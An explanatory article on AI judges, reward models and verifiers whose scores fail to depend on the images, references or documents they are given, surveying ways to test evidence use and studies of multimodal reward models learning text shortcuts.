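# Judges that ignore the evidence they are given when scoring AI outputs

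## What does it mean for a judge to ignore its evidence?

AI developers often use a model, called a *judge*, to score or rank another model's outputs. Judges supply the training signal for new models, pick the best of several drafts and grade benchmarks, because people are too slow and expensive for this work. Besides the question and the answer, a judge often receives *evidence*, which is material that should affect the score, such as an image, a reference answer, a retrieved document, a test result or a tool's output. A judge ignores its evidence when the score stays much the same whatever the evidence contains. Researchers found this behaviour in many judges in 2025 and 2026, though some show far less of it than others.

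*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the judge, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, was given a bar chart of TikTok accounts and two answers to the question of how many likes Charli D'Amelio had on her content. One answer gave the correct figure, 5,200 million, in a short sentence. The other gave 5.2 million, a thousand times too low, and added that the chart shows likes for several users and that she comes first on the list. GPT-4o preferred the longer, wrong answer, even though the judging procedure was meant to prevent this. The judge first had to write a corrected answer from the chart and the two candidates, and then compare the candidates with it. Its corrected answer also put the count at 5.2 million and cited the bar chart as proof.

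In this example the judge chose between two answers, but many judges score each answer using a rubric. *POLYCHARTQA* (2025), a benchmark of chart questions in several languages, uses a one-to-five scale on which an answer gets a 2 if its core claim is wrong according to the chart and a 1 if it is entirely false. A judge that gave the 5.2 million answer a 5 would make the same mistake as GPT-4o.

### Three kinds of judge

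A *reward model* is a judge that developers train on preference data, meaning pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and it outputs a numerical score. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built theirs from InternVL2-8B, an open model that takes images and text. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into a score. Their reward model takes an image, a question and one answer as input. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, so the model being trained learns to produce whatever scores well. Developers also use reward models after training to select one response from several candidates.

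A prompted evaluator is a general-purpose model with grading instructions in its prompt, so it needs no special training. Such models do much of the grading on benchmarks with open-ended answers. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tried 13 small open models as judges on chart questions and captions. Each judge received the chart and either one answer to rate from 1 to 5 or two answers to choose between. Some set-ups also included the correct answer as a reference. Some benchmarks instead have the judge rank a whole set of answers.

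A *verifier* has the narrowest job, which is to decide whether an output is correct or supported. It may be a model or a deterministic program. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses both, for rewards in training and for grading afterwards. Depending on the dataset, a program checks for an exact match with the known answer, tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, or runs generated code against test cases. For looser questions, a small language model receives the question, the known answer and the predicted answer, and replies yes or no.

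A program that compares two strings cannot ignore its evidence, because the comparison is all it does. But *ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls such verifiers brittle to paraphrase and incapable of partial credit, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most where answers are hard to check. Developers therefore have good reasons to replace programs with models, but a model can give a score that does not depend on the evidence it was given.

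The terms "judge" and "verifier" have no settled meanings. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reserves "judge" for a model that forms an overall opinion and "verifier" for one that confirms correctness, while *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) counts both reward models and prompted judges as verifiers. Here, "judge" covers all of these models, since they can all fail in the same way.

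Judges can receive different evidence for the same task. *Chartographer* (2026) tests models on charts, but gives its judge the question, the target answer and the model's answer without the chart. The judge decides whether the two answers match, so its evidence is the target answer and it doesn't need to be able to read charts. ARM-Thinker, a reward model, instead gathers its own evidence by cropping and enlarging part of an image or retrieving pages from a long document.

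### The score as a function, and how training sets it

A judge takes a question *q*, evidence *e* and an answer *a*, and computes a score s(q, e, a). *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) uses the same form for image judges, with whole-number scores from 1 to 10. *Evidence use* is how much s changes when the relevant evidence changes and everything else stays fixed. A judge with no evidence use computes some function t(q, a), even though *e* is in its input.

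Reward models usually get their scores from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each training example contains a question, its evidence, the preferred answer a⁺ and the rejected answer a⁻. The model turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a⁺ wins:

P(a⁺ beats a⁻) = σ( s(q, e, a⁺) − s(q, e, a⁻) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the loss

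L = −E [ log σ( s(q, e, a⁺) − s(q, e, a⁻) ) ]

where E is the average over all examples in the preference dataset and log is the natural logarithm. If the two answers score the same, an example adds 0.69 to the sum behind that average. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points it adds 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points it adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes preferred answers up and rejected answers down until the order is right by a comfortable margin.

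The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Any part of the score that depends on *q* and *e* alone cancels in the subtraction, so a new chart could raise or lower both scores equally without changing the loss. A test of whether a reward model uses the chart should therefore measure how the gap between the two scores changes with the chart. Nothing in the formula requires the score to depend on *e*. If some function t(q, a) already puts the answers in the right order, the loss can fall close to zero without the chart.

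### Five routes to the same bad score

Suppose a judge gives the 5.2 million answer a 5. At least five different faults could have caused that score, and the score alone is not enough to identify which.

A judge may never receive the evidence, because an upload fails or a script forwards the text and drops the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models visual questions from 20 categories without the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Those models were answering questions, but judges behave similarly. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the calculation needed numbers from an image that the experimenters had replaced with a black one. The judge still marked the response favourably because the arithmetic was sound. Likewise, a judge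 that never received the TikTok chart could praise the 5.2 million answer for reading the bar correctly.

A judge can also receive the chart but misread it. Asked for the value of the bar without seeing any candidate answers, it wrongly replies 5.2 million. This is a failure of vision, but strictly speaking the judge still uses the chart, because a different bar would produce a different score. Such failures have become uncommon on simple charts. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), the weakest skill of the judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was reading values off the marks of known-good charts, which it did with 96.5% accuracy.

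It is more puzzling when a judge reads the chart correctly but does not apply that reading. For example, it may give 5,200 million when asked directly but still accept 5.2 million when grading. This is called *response anchoring*, meaning that the judge adopts the answer's own description of the evidence. Zou and colleagues give a clear example using a photograph of an open book. When asked what was at the top of the left page, GPT-4o gave the correct heading. When acting as a judge, it placed that heading on the right page, as the wrong answer had done, and therefore rejected the correct answer.

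Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often misreading and anchoring occur. They altered only a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, in correct answers and checked whether the judge preferred the original. When it did not, they asked the judge the visual question directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 30.5% of the comparisons wrong. In 14.0% of all comparisons it also failed the direct question, and in 16.4% it answered that question correctly but still misjudged the comparison. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model built for judging, the two figures were 9.4% and 14.1%.

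This split is imperfect, because a model can answer a question correctly without reading the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), for 46% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly with no image. Some of Park and colleagues' anchoring cases may therefore come from judges that guessed the direct answer correctly without making out the detail. But anchoring still occurs in stronger models. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 mini, easy questions that they answered with 93% accuracy on average. The same judges accepted 16% of deliberately wrong answers to those questions, and 23% when a persuasive argument accompanied the answer.

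A judge may also read the evidence correctly but override it with *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. In the chart case, its training text may have put the account's likes in the low millions, making 5,200 million look like a misprint. This effect is easiest to isolate with written references. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answer with a different one and found that judges often failed to grade against the replacement. The failure almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's parametric knowledge, so the judges could evidently follow the procedure and failed because the reference conflicted with their training. If the same conflict causes the error in the chart case, changing the account name to an invented one should remove it, whereas an error caused by anchoring would persist under any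 name.

A judge may also ignore its evidence because the text alone reveals the right verdict. This is the hardest of these cases to notice, because the judge is usually right. POVID, one of the preference datasets that Li and colleagues studied, contains rejected answers that its makers produced by inserting false details into good ones. The insertions tended to add description that the question had not asked for. This stylistic difference was enough for a reward model trained and tested without any images to pick the preferred answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 100% with images. Such a difference is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere.

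The TikTok case also fits this pattern. Zou and colleagues drew much of their data from a benchmark in which human annotators preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs. Always picking the more informative answer would therefore have matched people slightly more often than GPT-4o did when it was given the images (66%). This rule fails on the pair about likes.

This last problem has a well-known precedent in visual question answering, where models answer questions about pictures. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed that on the field's main dataset, answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the picture, scored 87%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) described models that answered "2" to "how many" questions whatever the picture. To counter this, Goyal and colleagues paired each question, where they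 could, with two similar images that called for different answers, and the accuracy of existing models dropped.

These routes can be hard to tell apart even with the judge's written reasoning. Zou and colleagues suggest that, on the likes question, GPT-4o either lacked the necessary visual or reasoning ability or was swayed by the more informative answer while writing its correction. The first problem would require a better model, while the second might only require having the judge read the chart before it sees any candidate answer.

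### Sensitive to the right things

Goyal and colleagues' paired images also suggest a standard for judges. If someone redraws the chart so that the bar stands at 5.2 million, the answer that deserved a 2 now deserves a 5. If they only change the colour of the bars or save the file at slightly lower quality, every score should stay the same. Lee and colleagues build their benchmark on this standard. A good judge lowers the score when someone removes essential evidence or replaces it with something that does not fit, and keeps the score the same when a change is irrelevant to the answer. They call such a judge "discerning", and one that reacts to every change "volatile".

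More sensitivity is therefore not always better, as two of the tested judges show. Scores on both tests below range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal.

| Judge | Lowers the score when an unrelated image replaces the right one | Keeps the score when a text-only question gains an irrelevant image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.25 | 0.97 |

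Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result of all the judges on mismatched images and one of the worst on irrelevant ones. LLaVA-Critic-72B, an open model trained for judging, had the best result on irrelevant images, but a judge can be stable on that test just by making little use of images. Ranking the judges on either test alone would have put the wrong one first for some uses.

Whether a change is relevant depends on the question. Halving another account's bar should not affect the verdict on Charli D'Amelio's likes, but it could reverse the verdict if the question were who came second.

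## How can you test whether a score depends on the evidence?

A judge can reach the right verdict through a shortcut in the text, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether it used the evidence. Testers need to check separately whether the task needs the evidence and whether the judge uses it. They can estimate how much the task in a given dataset needs the evidence by training a model without it. To test the judge itself, they can change the evidence and see whether the score changes.

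### Does the task need the evidence?

Write Y for the correct verdict, such as which of two answers is better, and Q, A and E for the question, the answers and the evidence. What the evidence contributes is the conditional mutual information between Y and E:

I(Y; E | Q, A) = H(Y | Q, A) − H(Y | Q, A, E)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the verdict, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. The first term is the uncertainty left after reading the question and the answers, and the second is the uncertainty left after also seeing the evidence. If the first is 0.8 bits and the second is 0.1, the evidence contributes 0.7 bits per item. If the question and answers are enough to determine the verdict, the evidence contributes nothing, and a judge that ignores it can score as accurately on those items as one that uses it.

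Nobody can compute these entropies exactly for ordinary language, but an *evidence-free baseline*, a judge trained or tested with the evidence removed, gives an upper limit on what the evidence contributes. The evidence can contribute at most H(Y | Q, A), and the baseline's average loss on new items, in bits, is at least that large. So if the baseline's average loss is 0.1 bits per item, the evidence adds at most 0.1 bits. The baseline's accuracy also limits how much accuracy the evidence can add. On POVID, the text-only reward model of Li and colleagues left only half a percentage point for the images to add. A poor baseline gives a loose limit, so testers should use the best one they can build.

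Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turned this into a routine check on datasets. They fine-tune the same type of model with and without some part of the input, and treat the difference in loss as the information that this type of model can use. They count anything under 0.01 bits as zero. One of their cases was SNLI, a dataset in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or neither. The premise corresponds to the evidence and the hypothesis to the answer. The words that the two sentences share, with everything else masked, carried 0.289 of the dataset's 0.969 usable bits. In preference datasets, they found that the difference in length between the two answers often reveals which one was preferred.

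The same subtraction works on single items, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) showed for models trained with and without their input. Suppose a model without the evidence gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5, and a model with the evidence gives it 0.95. The evidence added log₂(0.95 / 0.5) = 0.93 bits of information about the verdict, so the item is a good one for testing judges.

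A baseline that does well without the evidence does not show that a judge ignores it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that the baseline is a different model from the one that receives the full input, so its success shows that the data contains clues to the answer, but not whether the full model relies on them. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took items that a baseline had labelled correctly without the context and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input still used the edited context, despite strong clues favouring the original label.

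A weak baseline also doesn't prove that the data are free of shortcuts. Suppose every image has a small letter in one corner, every answer also contains a letter, and the answer is right exactly when the two match. Neither letter predicts anything by itself, so a text-only baseline does no better than chance. But a judge could score 100% by comparing the letters and ignoring the rest of the image. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) found patterns of this kind in SNLI. In one cluster of training examples, the premise mentions a camera, the hypothesis mentions a child crying, and the label is always "contradiction".

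### Putting a number on a change in score

To find out whether a judge uses its evidence, testers have it score the same answer twice, once as normal (y) and once after a change (ŷ). Lee and colleagues have one formula for changes that should lower the score and another for changes that should leave it alone. Bias-Deviation (BD) covers the first kind:

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), over items where y > 1

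It gives the fall as a share of the largest fall possible, since 1 is the lowest score. Bias-Conformity (BC) covers the second kind, on a scale that runs up to S:

BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, S − y)

If a judge lowers a score from 9 to 7 on a scale of 1 to 10, it has deducted 2 of the 8 points it could have, so BD is 2/8 = 0.25. The largest possible change in either direction is also 8 points, so BC is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If the experimenters had removed an essential chart, a BD of 0.25 is a poor result, because the judge deducted only a quarter of the points it could have. If they had only recoloured the bars, the score should not have changed, and the fall lowers BC from 1 to 0.75.

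BD and BC don't have to add up to 1. For example, a fall from 5 to 3 gives a BD of 0.5 and a BC of 0.6, because a score of 5 can rise by 5 but fall by only 4. A rise from 7 to 9 counts as zero for BD, even though it would be strange for a judge to score an answer higher after its evidence was removed.

Random variation in a judge's scores can also look like a response to the evidence. If a judge gives an answer 9 on the first reading and then, with nothing changed, 8 or 10 with equal probability, its BD is 0.06, because the formula counts falls and ignores rises. Scoring unchanged items twice shows how much of a BD is noise. A judge that gives everything a 9 gets a perfect BC without using the evidence. Lee and colleagues ran each judge three times and reported how much its scores varied between runs and between items, which reveals both problems.

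Both formulas take one answer at a time, so for a reward model trained on pairs of answers, testers also need to check the difference between the two answers' scores.

### Blanking the evidence

The *blanking test* is the simplest to run. The experimenter replaces the evidence with an empty or uniform input, such as a black image, keeps everything else the same and compares the scores. In Lee and colleagues' example, GPT-5.1 judged an answer whose calculation used numbers along a drawn spiral. It gave the answer 10 out of 10 both with the picture and with a black image, and in the second case its written feedback still described the numbers on "the spiral in the image". When the item needs the picture, an unchanged score like this is strong evidence that the score doesn't depend on it.

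A drop in score is harder to interpret because black images are rare in judges' training data. The judge may have relied on the missing evidence, or it may only have reacted to an unusual input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* rejects the method for this reason. Lee and colleagues measured this side effect by adding a blank image to text-only tasks, where it should make no difference. BC was 0.95 for GPT-5 mini, 0.96 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 0.97 for LLaVA-Critic-7B, so the blank image had a small effect on scores, part of which may be ordinary variation between runs.

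Another objection is that a judge told to give a number from 1 to 10 has no way to decline when evidence is missing. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with the same three judges and an "N/A" option. When only the image was black, GPT-5 mini declined to score 9% of the items, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 16% and LLaVA-Critic-7B 5%. When the question was missing as well, GPT-5 mini declined 87% and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 96%, so these two could use the option but seldom did when only the image was missing. On the black-image items that the three judges still scored, BD was between 0.12 and 0.16, no better overall than before. The objection still has some force, because the new instruction allowed N/A for instructions or responses that were unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess, but didn't say that a black image made a response impossible to assess.

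When the evidence is text, testers can leave it out. This is a more natural input, since many judges in use see only a question and an answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran three judges with and without the source document on a benchmark of factual claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. Chance is 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

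One of their examples shows where the difference comes from. An assistant had replied that the retrieved passages did not allow it to determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house. Without the passages, a judge found no fault with this reply in three runs. With them, it pointed out that the first passage gave a range of prices per square foot. Even a skilled judge could not have found that error from the reply alone. Comparisons like this one require correct labels, but unlike a change in score, they measure whether the evidence improves the judge's verdicts.

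### Swapping the evidence

A *swap test* replaces the evidence with other evidence of the same type, so the input looks ordinary. In the easier version, the replacement is unrelated to the question, and the score should fall. Lee and colleagues tested an answer that added two sums from a 1970s financial report and checked them against the budget total. They replaced the report with a photograph of elephants. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct wrote in its feedback that the image showed elephants in water and contained no financial data, but that this did not affect the task, and it approved the calculation. The model had identified the image correctly, so the error was in its grading.

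In the stricter version, the replacement reverses the correct verdict, as the redrawn TikTok chart does. Testers could show the judge both answers with each chart. A judge that uses the chart changes its preference when the chart changes, but a judge that computes some t(q, a) prefers the same answer both times, so it is right exactly once in every set. If testers count only the sets that a judge gets right both times, such a judge scores zero, whatever shortcuts the answers contain, while random guessing would score 25%.

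The choice of replacement affects the result. *Judging Against the Reference* compared random replacements for a reference answer with plausible ones, and judges generally lost more accuracy with the random ones. One random replacement, for a question about the best goalkeeper, was Joyce John II, who is neither a goalkeeper nor a footballer. A judge that overrules this reference may still follow a believable one, so a test that uses only random replacements would exaggerate how often the judge disregards references in normal use.

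Replacing the evidence with an unrelated document can also serve as a control. Kumar and colleagues gave judges a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the right one, and the number of false complaints per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. The benefit of the right document therefore came from its content, not just from its length.

Swapping the evidence can also change the task. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested whether models depend on the legal authority they cite in their reasoning by substituting another authority and checking whether the verdict changed. But a different authority can raise a different legal question, and a model may change its verdict for that reason. The study added a condition with no authority, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. Swapping a rubric criterion causes the same problem, since it gives the judge a new task. Redrawing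 a chart avoids it because the question about the likes stays the same.

### Editing the answer

Testers can also keep the evidence fixed and edit the answer slightly so that it contradicts the evidence, for example by changing only "5,200 million" to "5.2 million". The judge should then lower its score or reverse its verdict. Changing a number in a sentence takes less work than redrawing a chart, and it directly tests whether the judge detects the kind of error it is meant to catch.

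*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied the method to HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. A probe had already shown that the text of the criteria, without any answer, partly predicted the judge's decisions. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, which could explain this result even if the judge was using the responses. So the experimenters kept each conversation and criterion the same and changed the response to reverse the correct verdict. The judge reversed its verdict in 37.7% of 493 pairs of original and changed responses. Ambiguous criteria and badly constructed responses may account for some of the failures, and having people check a sample of the pairs would show how many.

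Passing this test does not prove that a judge used the evidence, because the edit changes *a* and leaves *e* alone. If the edit makes the answer implausible or clumsy, a judge can reject it without consulting the evidence, as happened with the inserted details in POVID. Running the same pairs again without the evidence can reveal this. If the judge still prefers the unedited answer about as often, its success came from the text of the answers.

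You can also change a cue that you suspect is influencing the judge and leave the evidence alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) did this with judges that read the record of an AI agent's work and locate the step where it went wrong. It moved the suspected cue to another place in the record and left the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer came from the cue. For charts, you could add an unrequested detail to a correct answer. If the score falls, the judge is responding to the style.

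### Comparing the judge with an evidence-free baseline

The fourth design uses the baseline to sort the test items. Li and colleagues train two reward models from the same starting weights on the same preference pairs, one with images and one without. The text-only model then divides a test set from a different source into the pairs it gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) is the accuracy of the model with images on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. Here is an invented example with 200 pairs:

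| Text-only baseline | Pairs | Judge correct | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Wrong | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All pairs | 200 | 168 | 84% |

SFD is 95 − 40 = 55 percentage points. Despite an overall accuracy of 84%, the judge is right only 40% of the time when the text misleads, which is worse than random guessing. Li and colleagues found SFD values from 14.2 to 57.5.

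The table also shows that the judge gained little from having images. It beat the baseline, which was right on 80% of the pairs, by only 4 points. *Auditing Failure Attribution* splits such a difference into gains and losses. Here the judge corrected 16 of the baseline's mistakes but got 8 pairs wrong that the baseline had right. Reporting only the gains would have doubled the apparent improvement.

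A judge that copies all the baseline's verdicts has an SFD of 100, and one that flips a coin has an SFD of about zero, so a low value is little evidence that a judge uses the images unless its accuracy is also high. A high value can have causes other than ignoring the images. The pairs the baseline gets wrong may be harder for everyone, and they tend to include more wrongly labelled pairs, on which a judge that reads the image correctly is marked wrong. This group is also often small, and with 40 pairs, the 40% accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Blanking the images on those 40 pairs would help to separate the explanations, because a judge whose verdicts hardly change was not using the images there.

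### Checking that a test set needs its evidence

All four designs work best on items that can't be settled from the text alone. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one of the most thorough audits of this kind, examined 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 public benchmarks to find out how many require more than one image.

First, four open models from different families tried to answer each item from one image at a time, with the answer options in every rotation to rule out lucky guesses. If all four answered correctly in every rotation with the same image, the item was removed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol then independently answered each remaining item from the text alone and again with all the images, and named any single image that was enough. A person resolved their disagreements, and the four open models made a final pass over the corrected items. In all, 24.2% of the original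 items could be answered from one image or from the question alone. For MaRVL, a benchmark of statements about pairs of photographs, the figure was 55.8%.

To check the audit, Cho and colleagues tested 23 other open models on samples of kept and removed items. They greyed out all the images, then all but one, then none, and calculated a recovery ratio:

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only)

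If a model scores 40% from the text alone, 60% with one image and 65% with all the images, one image provides 20 of the 25 points gained from all of them, so ρ is 0.8. The median ρ over the 23 models was 0.78 on the removed items and 0.18 on the kept ones, so the audit had largely separated the items where one image provides most of the gain from those where it doesn't.

To answer the usual objection to blank inputs, the researchers repeated the test with images from other items instead of grey ones. Every model still recovered more on the removed items, with a median ratio of 0.65, compared with 0.14 on the kept items. Results for individual models varied much more between the two kinds of replacement. On the kept items, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a ratio of 0.47 with grey images and −0.06 with swapped ones, which is a good reason not to rank individual models using only one kind of replacement.

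Auditing items to ensure they require the evidence does not ensure that a model will use it. Models often answered from one image even on items that need several. When Qwen3.5-9B got an item wrong that the audit had kept, its answer matched one it had given from a single image 75% of the time, compared with 49% for a wrong option picked at random.

It is sometimes unclear whether an item needs the evidence. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 82.3% of a sample, and with the audit's verdicts on 82.6% of their answers. Lee and colleagues had 12 people reject any question that could be answered without its image. That check is not enough for judges, because even when a question requires the image, the candidate answers can reveal the verdict, as they do in POVID. An audit for judges also has to show the auditors the candidate answers and have them guess the verdict before they see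 the evidence.

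## Do reward models trained on image preferences learn to score without the image?

Reward models trained on image preferences often learn to score without the image when the text of the answers is enough to predict which one was preferred. The most detailed evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained one InternVL2-8B reward model on each of three preference datasets and tested every model on all three. The datasets cover similar tasks, such as captioning and questions about pictures, but their makers produced the preferences in different ways. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged four answers to each of about 79,000 instructions. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in model answers to about 5,000 instructions. For POVID, the makers inserted false details into about 16,000 good answers to create the rejected ones.

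### Removing the image

Li and colleagues first tested each model on new pairs from its own training dataset, with and without images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
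| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

The second row is the evidence-free baseline. Text alone is enough to predict nearly all the verdicts that a model with images gets right, so a model could learn to score these pairs without using the images. The last row is for the model trained with images. On POVID, it got all 400 test pairs right with the images and about five wrong without them. On VLFeedback, it lost 4.6 points without the images, so they made some difference there.

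Even the last row doesn't prove that the model ignored the images when it had them. If the image and the wording favour the same answer, a judge that uses both can still choose correctly when one is removed. Such a judge differs from one that ignores the image only on pairs where the wording favours the wrong answer. A dataset with different patterns of wording should contain more of these pairs.

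### Moving to another dataset

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy when tested on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% when tested on other datasets. The POVID model scored 100% on its own test set but slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The VLFeedback model generalized best, but its accuracy still fell by 18.1 points on RLHF-V.

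To test whether text shortcuts caused this, Li and colleagues calculated Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD), which is how much less accurate the full model is on pairs its text-only counterpart gets wrong than on pairs the counterpart gets right. SFD averaged 39.5 points over the six cross-dataset tests.

With two answers to choose from, SFD also measures how often the models agree. Where the text-only model is right, the full model agrees with it by being right, and where the text-only model is wrong, the full model agrees by being wrong. The average of the two agreement rates is therefore

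(100 + SFD) / 2

Unrelated models would agree 50% of the time and identical ones 100%. An SFD of 39.5 corresponds to about 70% agreement, the lowest value (14.2) to 57%, and the highest (57.5) to 79%. The full model agrees with the text-only one much more often than chance, but the two still often disagree. Li and colleagues conclude that text shortcuts heavily dominate the scoring, which fits the upper end of this range better than the lower end. Some agreement is also normal between two models that share their starting weights and training pairs, and calculating SFD for a judge already known to use images would show how much.

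### What gives the answer away

The clearest case is POVID, where a model can mark down any answer that contains unrequested description without checking whether the description is true. Li and colleagues show that this shortcut is fragile. When they slightly reworded both answers to one question, neither the full model nor the text-only model gave the correct answer the higher score.

Length is a simpler cue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to favour short answers would be wrong on about two thirds of RLHF-V, which may partly explain why the POVID model scored below 50% on that dataset. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the RLHF-V model still scored 75.0% on POVID, where a preference for long answers would usually mislead it. Li and colleagues also removed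 examples from each test set until the preferred answer was no more likely than the rejected one to be longer. The text-only models lost only a little accuracy on their own datasets, so they must have learned other cues in the wording.

Another experiment tested whether models rely on text because the details of an image are hard to extract. InternVL2 cuts an image into sub-images before encoding it, and using more sub-images captures finer detail. Raising the maximum number of sub-images did not change accuracy within each dataset. Across datasets, accuracy generally rose and SFD fell, except for the VLFeedback model, which was already the most robust. But going from 6 sub-images to 12 hardly changed SFD, so finer detail solved only a small part of the problem.

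### What else could cause the drop?

A fall in accuracy on a new dataset has many possible causes, and dependence on text is only one of them.

Too little training data is unlikely to explain the POVID model's poor results on other datasets. Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 instructions, and the resulting model still averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the full set. The POVID model, trained on 16,000 instructions, averaged 53.9%. The instruction counts aren't directly comparable, because VLFeedback's four answers per instruction can yield six pairs, so 3,000 instructions may provide as many as 18,000 pairs. Still, adding more VLFeedback data made almost no difference. Larger models did better overall, but the 2-billion, 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions all did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

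Another explanation is harder to rule out: the datasets may differ in what counts as a better answer. Their labels come from GPT-4V's overall preferences, human corrections and artificial errors, so a judge that made full use of every image could still learn one standard and fail on another. Li and colleagues assume that the three share a common standard. The best support for this comes from their remedy, which gives more weight to training pairs that are hard for the text-only model. It raised average accuracy across datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% with the same data and labels, so conflicting standards can't explain at least 10 of the 23 points lost.

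The models may also have lacked the visual skill to do better. Li and colleagues froze the vision encoder, which converts the image into a form the language model can use, so training could not teach it to register new details. Preference training might even favour models with weaker visual reasoning. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) studied reward models that score generated images and found that no existing model trained on human preferences was strong at both predicting preferences and visual reasoning. Those models score the image itself, so the result applies only indirectly to judges that receive an image as evidence.

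A more direct test would remove or swap the images while the full model judges pairs from a new dataset, but Li and colleagues report removing images from the full model's input only for tests within each dataset. The evidence that the model relies on a shortcut is still strong for POVID, because the shortcut is nearly perfect, its source is known, and the model fails where the shortcut fails. The evidence is weaker for VLFeedback, because removing the images hurt performance more and the model transferred better to other datasets.

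### Do newer datasets have the same problem?

Researchers have since found similar failures with newer data and models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DT2IT-MRM* that several newer datasets also link quality to writing style. In MM-RLHF, for example, people ranked answers from a fixed group of models, and the stronger models won more often, so a reward model can learn to recognise their writing. To avoid this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the competing answers to each question from a single model wherever possible.

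They then trained reward models on either 50,000 existing pairs from MM-RLHF or 50,000 of the new pairs. Training on MM-RLHF gave 94.7% accuracy on that dataset's own benchmark but only 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. Training on the new pairs gave 77.1% and 75.9%. This resembles the pattern that Li and colleagues found, though style may not be the only reason for it. GPT-5.2 was given the correct answer when it scored the new answers, so the labels were probably better too. All of these models also had images throughout, so the comparison can't separate dependence on text from other failures to generalise.

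Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, controlled the wording more tightly. They kept the open model Qwen3-VL frozen and trained only a small linear layer to score captions from its internal state. When people wrote the preferred captions and a model wrote the rejected ones, the layer learned to tell whether a person or a model had written a caption, and it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give about 50%. When the rejected caption belonged to a different image, accuracy reached 99% in training, but the benchmark score was lower than that of Qwen3-VL without this training, again because of length and style.

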